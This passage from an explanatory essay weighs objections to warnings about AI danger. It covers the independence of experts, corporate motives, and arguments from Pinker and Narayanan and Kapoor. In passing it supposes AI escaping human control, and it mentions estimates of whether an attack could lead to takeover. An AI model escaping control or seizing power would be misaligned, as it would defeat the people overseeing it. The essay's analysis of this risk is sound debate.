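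The charge is strongest against people who want a careful company to build superintelligence first. They ask everyone else to trust a few executives, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards fall short. The charge is much weaker against supporters of a ban, who want to stop every company from building superintelligence, including those their friends run. Amodei's proposal falls between the two, since he would let outside evaluators check the companies but leave the companies in charge.

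It also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. The Economist's worry about who owns a superintelligence becomes more urgent if the system would obey its owners. Otherwise, the owners' characters matter mainly because overconfident people are more likely to build it.

### Which objections bear on the danger

Most of these complaints could be true without making the warnings any less likely to be correct. AI could escape control even if donors had bought too much influence, companies had neglected discrimination, and transhumanism had grown out of eugenics. Talking Points Memo separates its objections to the movement from the question of AI's dangers more clearly than most hostile critics do. It calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and says that the number of AI doomers who hold them "gives me a lot of pause", but adds that one can't conclude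 from this that AI is fine.

The pause is reasonable because most people rely partly on experts to judge the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, then hears warnings from ten experts, each of whom is twice as likely to give one if it is real. If the experts reached their views independently, their warnings multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to about 91%. If nine are only repeating the tenth, the odds double, and the probability rises to about 2%.

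Experts' views on AI are only partly independent of one another. Many of the people who warn about it have read the same blogs, worked for the same organisations and taken money from the same funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts would be. The same applies to officials who repeat the president's view that the danger is a hoax.

If Michael is right that established companies are spreading fear to win favourable rules, their executives' warnings deserve less weight too. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. But he had spent formative years among London's rationalists, as Talking Points Memo notes, so his warning isn't independent of the community's other warnings.

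Objections to the reasoning behind the warnings would weaken them more than objections to the people making them. Pinker doubts that machines would be single-minded, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary safeguards can work. If either objection is right, the danger is smaller, however admirable the people warning about it are. Their character matters least when outsiders can check the evidence. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and its account doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of effective altruism. Estimates of whether such attacks could lead to a takeover still depend heavily on judgement, so it is fair to consider who is making them.
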